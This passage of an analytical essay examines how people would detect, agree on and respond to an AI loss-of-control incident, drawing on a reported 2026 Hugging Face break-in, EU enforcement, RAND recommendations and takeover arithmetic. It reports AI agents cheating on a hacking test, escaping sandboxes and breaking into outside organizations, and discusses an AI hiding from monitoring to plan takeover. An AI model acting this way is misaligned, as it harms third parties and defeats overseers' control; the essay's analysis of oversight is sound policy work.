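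That blackout would have been far easier to arrange than an AI shutdown because it required no foreign cooperation and no belief in a disputed threat. The author grants that people would try harder to survive than to honor an inventor, but only if they believed they were in danger. A long shutdown would also kill people. The blackout that began in the northeastern United States in 2003 lasted 29 hours and may have caused 90 deaths, and about 700 people died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. If a hospital used AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing the AI would look like letting 100 people die each week to prevent a disaster that might never come.

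Governments have sometimes acted much faster. On September 11, 2001, American officials ordered every civilian aircraft to land and cleared the sky of thousands of planes in about three hours. One agency had the authority to give the order, and everyone could see the attacks on television. With AI, there might be no agency with that authority, and the threat might not be so visible. The author points out that it isn't clear what would happen if the president ordered every AI laboratory to shut down tomorrow.

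However, people wouldn't always have to shut down everything, because an AI company can turn off one model or one group of agents with much less disruption. Booth reports that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that it had done this after an internal system slipped out of its sandbox, the restricted software environment meant to contain it. The 1931 example applies best to an AI that has spread through the whole economy or one whose developer refuses to act.

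### Noticing the escape

The best recent example of how people react is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Over a weekend in July 2026, the agents carried out thousands of actions inside the company's systems. Hugging Face noticed the attack and called the police, but didn't know who was responsible. It disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later.

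OpenAI could have noticed sooner. Researchers later found warning signs from two months earlier, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), and the company acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs. An employee told Booth that OpenAI carefully monitored agents on its main internal coding platform, but models being tested ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default. Anthropic had learned of one escape when a researcher eating lunch in a park got an email from the model.

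In these cases, people failed to check what the agents were doing, and companies can correct many of those failures. The agents also made little effort to stay hidden from their developers. An AI planning a takeover would have a stronger reason not to send the email.

### Agreeing on what happened

The public learned about the break-in within days but still disagreed months later about what it meant. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, called it "an important wake-up call". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, described a "panic over rogue synthetic minds" and argued that such language misdirects public concern. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, denied that the agents had been "cheating" or "hacking". He said OpenAI hadn't restricted them properly and they had followed a logical path to an outside server.

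The incident could have involved both poor restrictions and dangerous behavior by the AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's wasn't truly sealed, since the models could reach a service for downloading software. People can support a more secure sandbox whether they blame the sandbox or the AI. They are less likely to agree on halting development, which makes sense only if the AI itself is the problem.

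The middle step, agreement, can limit the whole response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 90% chance of noticing a takeover attempt, a 30% chance of agreeing in time on what they have noticed, and a 70% chance of then acting effectively. Their chance of stopping it is about 19%. Perfect detection would raise that only to 21%, while doubling the chance of agreement would raise it to 38%.

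COVID-19 shows that agreement can come late even when the evidence is public. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020 some observers extrapolated the rising case numbers, while others thought a very bad outcome unlikely but couldn't say exactly why. Many governments accepted enormous disruption within weeks, but by then the virus had spread around the world.

### Acting on it

OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the public about the break-in. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that the laws apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that an earlier version would have covered the case, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the law.

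The European Commission had more power to respond. On August 2, its AI Office gained the authority to enforce the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had requested information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose own model had gained access to three outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had first read the companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient.

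| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since Hugging Face's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 0 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 5 |
| August 2 | The AI Office can enforce the rules | 17 |
| October 14 | Its requests for information become public | 90 |
| December 6 | The Commission is still assessing the replies | 143 |

The Commission could open formal investigations in December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The decision might slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. If the Commission does open cases, the companies could contest them. Lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents, and some argue that a research exemption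 applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

This was an investigation of past conduct, and officials could probably move faster to stop an attack in progress. But the dates give some idea of how long ordinary procedures take. In 143 days, a rogue AI that started with 64 chips and added 50% a month would have about 430, still far too few to take over. An AI that companies were installing throughout the economy could become much harder to remove in the same time.

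AI companies can act without waiting for a regulator. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay counts against the MIRI author's expectation that companies will carry on, since a leading company chose to wait while its rivals did not.

The delay may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and so does work at other companies. The security improvements could still matter more than the postponement, because a model that can't escape is safer whenever it arrives. A longer postponement would probably require several companies to stop together, and they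 would first have to agree that the danger justified it.

### Plans for an emergency

A year before the Hugging Face attack, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined how governments and companies would handle such a crisis and found gaps at every stage. Governments had no shared framework for analyzing a loss of control, and experts disagreed about which AI abilities could cause one and which warning signs were best. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking.

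Companies' safety frameworks had no consistent rules for raising the alarm, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. RAND's team recommended agreeing on a definition and on criteria for detection, holding regular response exercises, and protecting employees who report problems. They also wanted governments to consider mandatory reporting and to track computing resources.

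Agreeing on a definition and a threshold in advance would help most with the middle step. Officials on September 11 didn't have to debate what an attack was. If companies and governments had agreed beforehand that an AI breaking into an outside network counts as a loss of control, they could have skipped part of the argument that followed the Hugging Face break-in. They would still need someone with the authority to act and a way to reach every copy of the AI.

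Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Their recommendations fit a sudden escape better than the handover in the MIRI essay, where the AI's owners give it those resources on purpose. A hospital wouldn't report installing a better system as an incident, and neither would a company that stopped reading its own code.
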